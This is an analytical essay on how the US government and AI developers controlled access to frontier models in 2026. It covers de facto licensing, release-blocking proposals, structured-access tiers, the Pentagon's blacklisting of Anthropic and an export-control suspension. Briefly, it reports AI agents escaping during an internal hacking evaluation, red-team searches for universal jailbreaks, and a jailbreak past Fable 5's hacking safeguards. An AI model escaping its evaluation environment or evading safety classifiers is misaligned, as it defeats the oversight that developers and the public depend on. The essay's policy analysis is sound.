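Conner makes his fullest case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the president has gained control over the standards models must meet, who gets early access to them and when the public can have them. He thinks the steps that led to this control together amount to licensing, though no single one does.

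Events in June and July support his view. On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview for a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had changed its plan for an open launch at the government's request. On 8 July, after OpenAI had waited 12 days, Axios reported that the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad release. No law required this permission, and the framework for such reviews didn't yet exist.

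According to Conner, OpenAI cooperated because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. A request is hard to refuse if the official making it has just restricted a competitor's products. OpenAI may also have agreed with the government about the danger, in which case its cooperation was partly voluntary. Either way, other developers could reasonably conclude that refusing would be risky.

The evidence that releases needed government approval is strongest for June and July. Whether every later release needed similar approval is less clear. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1, and the government isn't known to have overruled the company in either case. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how officials treated GPT-5.6, but two interventions are too few to show how the whole system works.

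In some ways, the arrangement is worse than licensing. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, get a written decision and appeal to a court. OpenAI had to wait, and it was not clear that it had any of these protections. Conner warns that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, though he does not say this has happened. His employer is a think tank close to the Democratic Party and a frequent critic of Trump, but the warning would apply equally to a Democratic president.

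Conner accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he thinks Congress may need to let presidents restrict a model temporarily. He would require public disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps let Congress override a restriction.

### Proposals for blocking power

Developers' proposals differ most over what a government should be able to do with a bad test result. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, would let the government block a release, or reverse it afterwards, if a model failed the required tests. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published eight days earlier, would make testing by CAISI mandatory but leave the release decision with the developer. Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's plan provision by provision in a markup of the same title, written for the Institute for Security and Technology.

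Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of models at the "true frontier" before release. In 2023, Microsoft had proposed licences for highly capable models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes hazard levels like those for nuclear facilities, with stronger safeguards at each higher level and independent examiners inside the companies.

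| Arrangement | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline and what follows | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (current) | Passing a classified hacking benchmark | Developer, under federal pressure | Up to 30 days; the developer may then proceed | Developers can submit unfinished models, but the order doesn't restrict internal use |
| Anthropic | Failing required tests | Government can block | Government can also reverse a release afterwards | Amodei's later proposals for speed limits and embedded evaluators would affect it |
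| OpenAI | A model among the most capable nears public release | Developer, after CAISI tests it and recommends safeguards | Statute sets the deadline; if CAISI misses it, the developer may release without penalty | Periodic outside assessments would cover it |
| Microsoft | A model at the "true frontier" nears release | Government sets the requirements and tests | Testing has to come before release | Possible legal limits on developing the most dangerous capabilities |
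| *A Safety and Security Framework* | The model's hazard level | Government sets safeguards; examiners check them | Agencies publish the hazard levels within six months | Examiners would work inside the company |

Mandatory testing does not necessarily include the power to block a release. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could conclude that a model was too dangerous, and the developer could still release it if it published the findings and explained its response. Khan says this makes "mandatory" closer to "advisory". She thinks publicity and the threat of lawsuits might be enough for many risks. They are much weaker protection against a catastrophe, because a court can't undo a biological attack by awarding damages.

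OpenAI's rule for missed deadlines would weaken the test further. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each submits one model every two months and CAISI can finish two evaluations a month. CAISI would receive 2.5 models a month, so one in five would be released without a finished evaluation. The most unfamiliar models might well be among them, because those would probably take longest to test.

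Under the opposite rule, no model could be released until CAISI had finished with it, and the queue would grow by half a model each month. Three would be waiting after six months, and some of them might be safe and useful. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline, instead of releasing the model automatically. That would help with a temporary rush, but only more staff or fewer submissions would fix a permanent shortage. She reads a draft House bill as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget. She expects competing with industry for scarce experts to be a bigger problem than getting computing power.

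Khan also questions whether CAISI needs to rely on certified private assessors, as OpenAI proposes for its periodic assessments. Private assessors make sense when a government has too many products to check itself. She argues that with only about five developers, officials could do the work directly, which might be quicker to arrange and easier to keep independent.

OpenAI's plan avoids giving one official the power to decide which AI models the public may use, which is a serious advantage after the events of June. But a government that can't legally block a release may still use threats or an unrelated law, leaving the company without clear rules or a prompt appeal. A narrow blocking power seems better. If a model failed a published type of test, the agency could delay it for a short, fixed period, and would need a court's approval to extend the delay. The agency could keep dangerous details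 secret while telling the public which kind of danger it had found.

Even a well-designed release check would have missed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents escaped during internal hacking evaluations, while OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards to measure the full danger. Nobody was proposing to sell that version. A release check would also miss a developer privately using its best model to build the next one.

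This is why some proposals, like Amodei's embedded evaluators and legal speed limits, now cover more than release. OpenAI has promised proposals on pacing. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Microsoft wants a debate about putting some capabilities off-limits. These ideas would give governments more influence over research, but would be harder to enforce than rules on release, because a training run is much easier to hide than a product.

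### What aircraft and nuclear plants can teach

Anthropic's plan borrows from aviation, and the November paper borrows from nuclear safety. In both industries, the company has to show that its product is safe enough before putting it into normal use. If the regulator hasn't finished, the aircraft doesn't carry passengers and the reactor doesn't run, which is the reverse of OpenAI's rule for a missed deadline.

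Aviation and nuclear regulators also control what happens before the product is ready. In the United States, even a prototype aircraft normally needs a special certificate for its test flights, and a company needs permission to start building a nuclear reactor. An AI law modelled on either system would cover dangerous experiments inside AI companies as well as the final release.

The comparison is weaker on evidence. Engineers know a lot about how metal cracks and reactors overheat, so they can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it treats full safety cases as a distant goal, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard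 to predict.

An AI regulator that demanded the same quality of evidence as an aviation regulator might have to reject every frontier model. A lower standard would let some through, but the word "licensed" could give customers more confidence than the evidence justified. Supporters of strict licensing can argue that a developer that can't show its model is safe shouldn't release it. Opponents can respond that this would keep useful models from hospitals and from software defenders, who already face attacks. The choice depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, and that is hard to estimate without the missing evidence.

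Officials can base nuclear hazard categories on physical facts, such as how much radioactive material a building contains, but there is no comparable quantity for the danger that a model will escape human control. The November paper proposes that federal agencies publish AI hazard levels, including levels for loss of control, within six months. That deadline looks optimistic. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting major cyberattacks, officials still hadn't settled which attacks companies must report.

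Nuclear licensing is also very slow by AI standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took nearly four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. A model would be long out of date by the time a review as slow as Vogtle's approved it. An AI regulator would have to license the developer's general process and test individual models only when they had changed substantially. The hard part would be defining a substantial change, since developers would have a strong reason to describe each new model as a minor update.

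Aviation also offers some reassurance about the Federation of American Scientists' objection. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both writes safety rules for aircraft and decides whether designs meet them, much as the NSA does for hacking. But the FAA's rules are public, companies and passengers can comment on proposed changes, and manufacturers can challenge decisions in court. Combining the two jobs seems less worrying when outsiders can see the rules and contest how officials apply them.

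Still, the FAA's power to block unsafe aircraft didn't prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The agency approved the plane in 2017, and two crashed within about two years, killing 346 people. The FAA had relied on Boeing's own staff for much of the checking, and Boeing later admitted that two employees had deceived the agency about the flight-control software. An AI agency that got most of its information from developers could likewise approve an unsafe model, even if it had all the legal powers it needed.

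After the second crash, regulators around the world were at least able to ground the aircraft. An AI agency could similarly order a developer to switch off a model that runs only on the developer's computers. That wouldn't work once the developer had published the weights, which is a good reason to make the check before publication much stricter than the check before a reversible release.

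## When the developer chooses who may use a model

Restricted access gives a developer an option between releasing a model to everyone and shelving it.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model in August. The staged release gave OpenAI nine months to look for problems, but each version went to everybody at the same time and couldn't be withdrawn afterward.

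When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights to itself and let approved users send requests to the model through its own service. The researcher Toby Shevlane later named this approach "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) explains that the approach is appealing because a developer that controls the service can enforce its rules, watch for misuse and cut off a user. The developer also decides who gets an account. This matters a great deal when the model can break into well-protected networks, though it mattered little while almost anyone could sign up for a chatbot.

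### Choosing the members of Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to find flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

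The announcement invited volunteer maintainers of open-source software to apply but gave no procedure for anyone else to do so. Organisations spent the next two months privately lobbying Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new member organisations in more than 15 countries, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It also gave a clearer reason for choosing them: a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

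This was a sensible way to choose the first members, because fixing a flaw in a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs the update. But Anthropic also had commercial interests in the choice. Amazon and Google are large investors in the company, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that had no access. Axios points out that selective access also lets developers earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. Almost anyone would have chosen most of the named partners, so their selection isn't evidence of favouritism. The choice of less famous members and the rejection of other applicants are harder to judge, and outsiders can't check those decisions.

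Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group got past the restriction and into the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model partly from information that hackers had stolen from another company. They reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, but they still had access two weeks later.

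David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, was not surprised, because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but this was a guess. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. If the group got in that way, choosing the companies more carefully would not have stopped it. A developer that withholds a model for safety reasons has to vet its own contractors at least as strictly as it vets its customers.

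### Thousands of flaws and few repairs

A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

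Anthropic was also using its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the public can follow the repairs. By September, the scans had found 26,153 possible flaws. Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that fewer than 10% had been reported to the people who maintain the software. Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 fixes and its summary page listed 421, a difference Garrity could not explain. Either count is less than 2% of the possible flaws. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, but he worked from Anthropic's own records.

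By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 findings. It had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers and knew of 629 fixes. The known fixes amounted to 1.7% of the findings, compared with 1.6% on the September summary page. Since September, maintainers had fixed about 200 more flaws, but the models had found almost 12,000 more.

These percentages make the results look somewhat worse than they are. Many findings are minor, some are false alarms, and maintainers may fix a flaw without telling anyone. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The percentages also leave out the members' own code, where repairs were probably faster. Anthropic's May update didn't report how many of their 10,000 flaws the members had fixed.

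The main shortage is of people to check reports and write fixes. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In the update that mentioned this, Anthropic also said that customers of its Claude Security product had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. They were quicker mainly because they were fixing their own code. This suggests that many organisations with enough staff could have improved their security substantially without Mythos Preview.

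### Whether a head start prevents harm

Anthropic defends Glasswing by arguing that defenders need more time than attackers. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and persuade customers to install it. If both get a powerful model on the same day, the attacker will often finish first. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations that concluded defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

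The best evidence for this defence comes from individual cases. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers fixed it before Anthropic published the details. The model also helped a bank in the programme stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

It is much harder to show that Glasswing prevented attacks on a large scale. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) notes that only three of Mozilla's 271 flaws warranted an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Mozilla often groups several bugs in one entry, so that count may understate what it found, but the flaws were certainly not 271 separate disasters. UC Today's *Cyber Apocalypse Overblown* reports a study that found attackers rarely exploit flaws discovered by AI. Defenders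 may have fixed those flaws in time, or attackers may never have wanted to use them.

The head start was also short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in April, the same month that Glasswing began. And a fix can temporarily increase the danger for anyone slow to install it, because attackers can study the update to find the flaw. A hospital outside the programme could therefore be less safe for a few weeks after a member publishes a fix.

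Glasswing probably prevented some attacks, but nobody has shown how many. Once criminals have comparable models, one way to find out would be to count how often they try to exploit flaws that Glasswing's members had already repaired. Anthropic and the members could start collecting that information now.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same model in two versions. Anyone could buy Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to the members of Glasswing. The versions differ in their classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a Fable 5 user asks about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. The classifiers also screen for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Mythos 5 doesn't have the hacking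 restrictions.

This design separates access to a model from access to its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic planned a similar version for selected biologists that would lift the biology restrictions but keep the hacking restrictions.

This arrangement depends on the classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. Anthropic then paid outsiders to look for a way around them, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. However, UK AISI made progress towards one in a short period of testing. Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent such methods completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch. To help catch them, it keeps most business customers' data from both versions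 for 30 days.

The classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic says they intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes people who never ask about security or science. Biochemists and security researchers would trigger them much more often.

In August, Anthropic added a way for people to get the results of Mythos 5's work without instructing it directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers can have the model scan their code, list flaws and suggest repairs, but can't ask it to write an attack. This seems the most promising way to help small organisations, since it requires much less trust in each user. It doesn't help professional testers, who need to try an attack to see whether a defence works.

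### Applying for trusted access

OpenAI also restricts access to its models' hacking abilities, but its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is more open because both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI considers applicants' identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion is vague and probably favours well-known applicants.

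In OpenAI's example, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an attack on a known flaw and offers defensive tools instead, while an approved user gets the attack code for a demonstration. GPT-5.5-Cyber is more permissive and goes to a smaller group of highly verified defenders, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak.

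In April, Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". On 30 April, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, as AppSec Santa (2026) recounts. The two competitors had good reason to criticise each other but adopted much the same policy, which is some evidence that both took the danger seriously. Their similar policies also left a defender refused by one company with few comparable models to use.

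In April, Anthropic started accepting applications for reduced safeguards on its weaker models. In October, it extended the scheme to Mythos and published detailed rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Checking flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
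| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Applicants for the lowest tier must prove their identity and describe their work. For the middle tier, a testing firm needs a recognised accreditation or something similar. A small firm without one must have existed for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

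### Who had to wait

In June, Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time. If 200,000 organisations and individuals needed access, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand of them.

After the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned bank executives about Mythos Preview, several large American banks began testing it. Many European banks were still waiting for access, so the French developer Mistral began building its own model. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access. European banks without access still benefited when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixed software they used, but nobody was using Mythos Preview to check the code those banks had written themselves.

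Smaller companies had the same problem and fewer people to deal with it. Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hurt them disproportionately. Independent researchers did a little better once the AI developers opened applications. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa reported that Claude blocked his work one morning and that he had approval by the afternoon. But under Anthropic's October rules, even a highly skilled individual can get only the lowest tier, and so can't use Mythos to develop test attacks. The rule is partly justified because individuals are harder to hold responsible than companies, but independent researchers find many serious flaws.

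Anthropic also refused a request for access to Mythos that a member of a Chinese think tank made at a meeting in Singapore in April. American officials were almost certain that Beijing had directed the request, while China's embassy in Washington said it wasn't familiar with the request and denied that the government was involved. Few people in Washington would have wanted Anthropic to agree, but a private company was making a decision that resembles arms export policy, and Chinese hospitals and power stations run much of the same software as those elsewhere.

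Countries without a leading AI developer can be unable to get access to a model, or can lose the access they have. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a US government order led it to suspend both for all customers. Cohere's Aidan Gomez, who had long warned about this kind of dependence, told Nolan that relying on a single supplier is a "structural risk" (*Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, 2026). The article also cites an estimate that the United States and China hold 90% of the world's computing power.

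Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, proposes three tests of whether a country really controls the AI it uses:

1. It can adapt the model to its needs and decide when to update it.
2. Its data stays on systems inside the country that no outside company can reach.
3. It can keep the system running if a supplier withdraws.

A foreign member of Glasswing would fail at least the first and third. Gomez accepts that most countries can't build everything themselves, so he wants democracies to pool their money behind a few "champions". Cohere would be an obvious candidate. It already sells models that run entirely on a customer's own computers, and it agreed in April to buy the German developer Aleph Alpha.

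The June suspension showed that the risk is real, but if a domestic model is much worse than Mythos at finding flaws, its owner will have reliable access to a tool that misses flaws attackers can find. Cohere can't cut off customers who run its models on disconnected systems. A government worried about foreign control wants this, but it gives up the main safety advantage of structured access, because Cohere couldn't stop a customer who misused a dangerous model.

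### What fair selection would require

Limited access doesn't have to be equal to be fair. A developer with a dangerous model has good reasons to start with whoever can protect the most people. But the applicants it refuses should be able to understand the decision and contest it, which requires at least four things:

- **Published criteria.** Applicants should know beforehand what they have to show.
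- **Reasons.** A refusal should be specific enough for the applicant to correct a mistake or fix a weakness.
- **Appeal.** Someone who didn't make the original decision, and preferably doesn't work for the developer, should be able to reverse it.
- **An end date.** The restriction should lapse unless the developer can justify it again.

Glasswing met almost none of these in April. Its announcement described the members in general terms but gave most organisations no criteria for applying. The June figure of 100 million people was more informative, although Anthropic did not explain how it reached it and applied it only to "most" members. Neither announcement offered reasons for refusals or a way to appeal. Anthropic hoped to make such models widely available once it had better safeguards. It partly did so after two months with Fable 5, but kept the hacking abilities restricted with no end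 date.

The need to act quickly is a reasonable excuse for some of this. Anthropic believed that similar models would soon spread, and a formal application process might have used up much of the head start. Issuing fifty invitations in an emergency is easier to defend than still choosing users that way six months later.

The October rules are a clear improvement. Anthropic now publishes detailed criteria, gives target times for two of the three tiers, and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. But it doesn't promise to give reasons for its decisions, and reapplying is not an appeal, because Anthropic decides again. It also reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A testing firm that built its business around Mythos could lose its main tool over a false alarm and have no way to get an independent review.

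The new rules also favour the organisations Anthropic had already chosen, because it moved existing Glasswing members into the highest tier. A new applicant for that tier has to show that it is authorised to test critical systems and that the middle tier isn't enough. Operating critical infrastructure doesn't qualify an applicant by itself. A power company outside the US would also have to accept the US government's involvement in the review. Requiring the original members to meet the same test within a few months would remove some of this advantage.

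In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run work like Glasswing, but in October it was still running the programme itself. An independent body could hear appeals and approve any extension of the restrictions, while Anthropic kept the power to suspend a user immediately when it suspected an attack.

### Access tiers run by public bodies

Toh and Jain would take more of the decision away from developers. Their proposal, MAIAM, sorts AI systems into three tiers. The first is for learning, and anyone could use those systems anonymously or download them. The second is for research and business, with identity checks that get stricter as the systems become more capable. The third is for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations could use, with a record of who did what. National AI safety institutes or an international standards body would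 set the criteria and oversee access.

An official would score a system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combined measure of its purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest score decides the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, purpose and safety)

Suppose an AI teaching assistant scores 1 for consequences and 1 for purpose and safety, but 2 for capability and 3 for autonomy because it can act for long periods without supervision. Its highest score puts it in the third tier, even though its average is below 2. This rule stops a developer from using a harmless purpose to excuse a dangerous ability, but one cautious score can also keep a useful system from the public.

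MAIAM differs from Anthropic's tiers mainly in sorting systems rather than users and tasks. All three of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos models, which would all belong in MAIAM's third tier. Officials would still have to choose between a large bank and a rural hospital, and MAIAM offers only broad criteria for that choice, such as legitimate need and organisational responsibility.

Fable 5 would be a difficult case because it is a frontier model, and under MAIAM a good safety record can widen access to a system only within its tier. On a strict reading, the public would lose Fable 5 altogether, even though its classifiers block nothing in the great majority of sessions. A better version of MAIAM would let officials assess a model together with its safeguards, provided that users can't remove them. Officials could then put Fable 5 in the second tier and Mythos 5 in the third.

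Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier models concentrates power, that weights sometimes leak, and that some developers will publish theirs anyway. Their plan also relies on public bodies having enough staff to decide who gets access. CAISI would struggle to do this on its current budget, given that Anthropic alone is already missing its two-week target for reviewing applications for a single tier.

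## When a government decides who may use a model

In 2026, the US government also decided who could use some frontier models. It told its own agencies and military contractors to stop using Claude, barred every foreigner from Anthropic's two newest models, and helped choose who gets powerful hacking models before the public does.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes in her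 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and a developer that has trained and tested a model is well placed to judge that. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law wasn't written to address. That is partly a claim about what a government may do to its citizens, and an AI company has no special authority on that question. The department isn't a neutral judge of it either, because it wants to use the model. Congress would be better placed to decide.

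On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed a company that the first would label too dangerous to use.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Some agencies blocked Claude the same day.

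### Two laws and two rulings

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier whose products could let someone interfere with sensitive systems. Hegseth relied on two laws that define the risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It won in California and lost in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

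| | Federal court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, by Judge Lin | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Acceptable, because the department had to move quickly |
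| Result | Anthropic won; the court set the designation aside | The department won; the exclusion stands |

In California, the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August, the government had backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said in the press.

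Lin also cited an email about a new contract that the memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice. Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here." She cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. It is hard to believe that officials who did these things seriously expected Anthropic to sabotage its software.

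Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, even with good intentions. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department will keep needing new versions.

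Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight in her decision to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer filed a brief supporting the government, but the problem he describes is real, because a commander can't easily plan around a model whose next version may come with new limits.

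The usual answer is to buy from someone else. Nobody disputed that the department could do this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Contractors make switching harder because they build Claude into products they sell to the department. The majority accepted that a clean break was simpler than examining every contractor's use of the model. This is a reasonable argument for keeping Claude out of military systems, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army shouldn't use Claude to write its advertisements. Hegseth's February announcement prohibited even that, and Lin found that he had no legal authority to prohibit it.

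Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, thought the law covered deliberate deception, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, calls the ruling a troubling precedent for defence contractors.

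Henderson's warning matters beyond this contract. If an open refusal can get a company treated as a security risk, a developer that doubts its model is safe for some military use has a reason to keep that doubt to itself.

At the end of November 2026, the dispute was unresolved. After Lin issued a temporary order in March, the administration took steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The Defense Department's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 law remained in force, and by early October the department had stopped using the company's products. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon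 Label* (2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

The government never made Anthropic permit the two uses. It didn't have to, because OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. One developer's limits can restrain a government only while no competitor will supply a similar model on looser terms.

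### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The June directive affected far more people. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government told it to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". It also reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

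Anthropic turned both models off for everyone on the day of the directive to make sure it complied, though CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Sorting customers by nationality would have been difficult. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that many businesses reach a model through their own software, which may pass on requests from staff in several countries or send requests automatically. Checking each customer's nationality at login would miss most of these users.

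The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually name particular customers, and a public rule often follows.

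If Commerce used such a letter in June, it stretched the method considerably. The restriction applied to every foreigner rather than to named customers, and Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The reported danger was also about hacking, which isn't obviously a matter of weapons of mass destruction. Officials may have had a better legal argument, but outsiders had no published text to check.

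Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a jailbreak that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. According to DW, the company said that the method was narrow and that its own tests had found only a few known bugs. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reports that the company also said other public models could do the same things, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

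Anthropic's last point is persuasive if its description of the jailbreak is right. No developer has shown that it can prevent jailbreaks completely, so a government that suspends a model over one narrow jailbreak could suspend any model on the same grounds. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and officials may have known of a more serious method or of someone already using it. Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, so it was partly guessing at what it had to answer.

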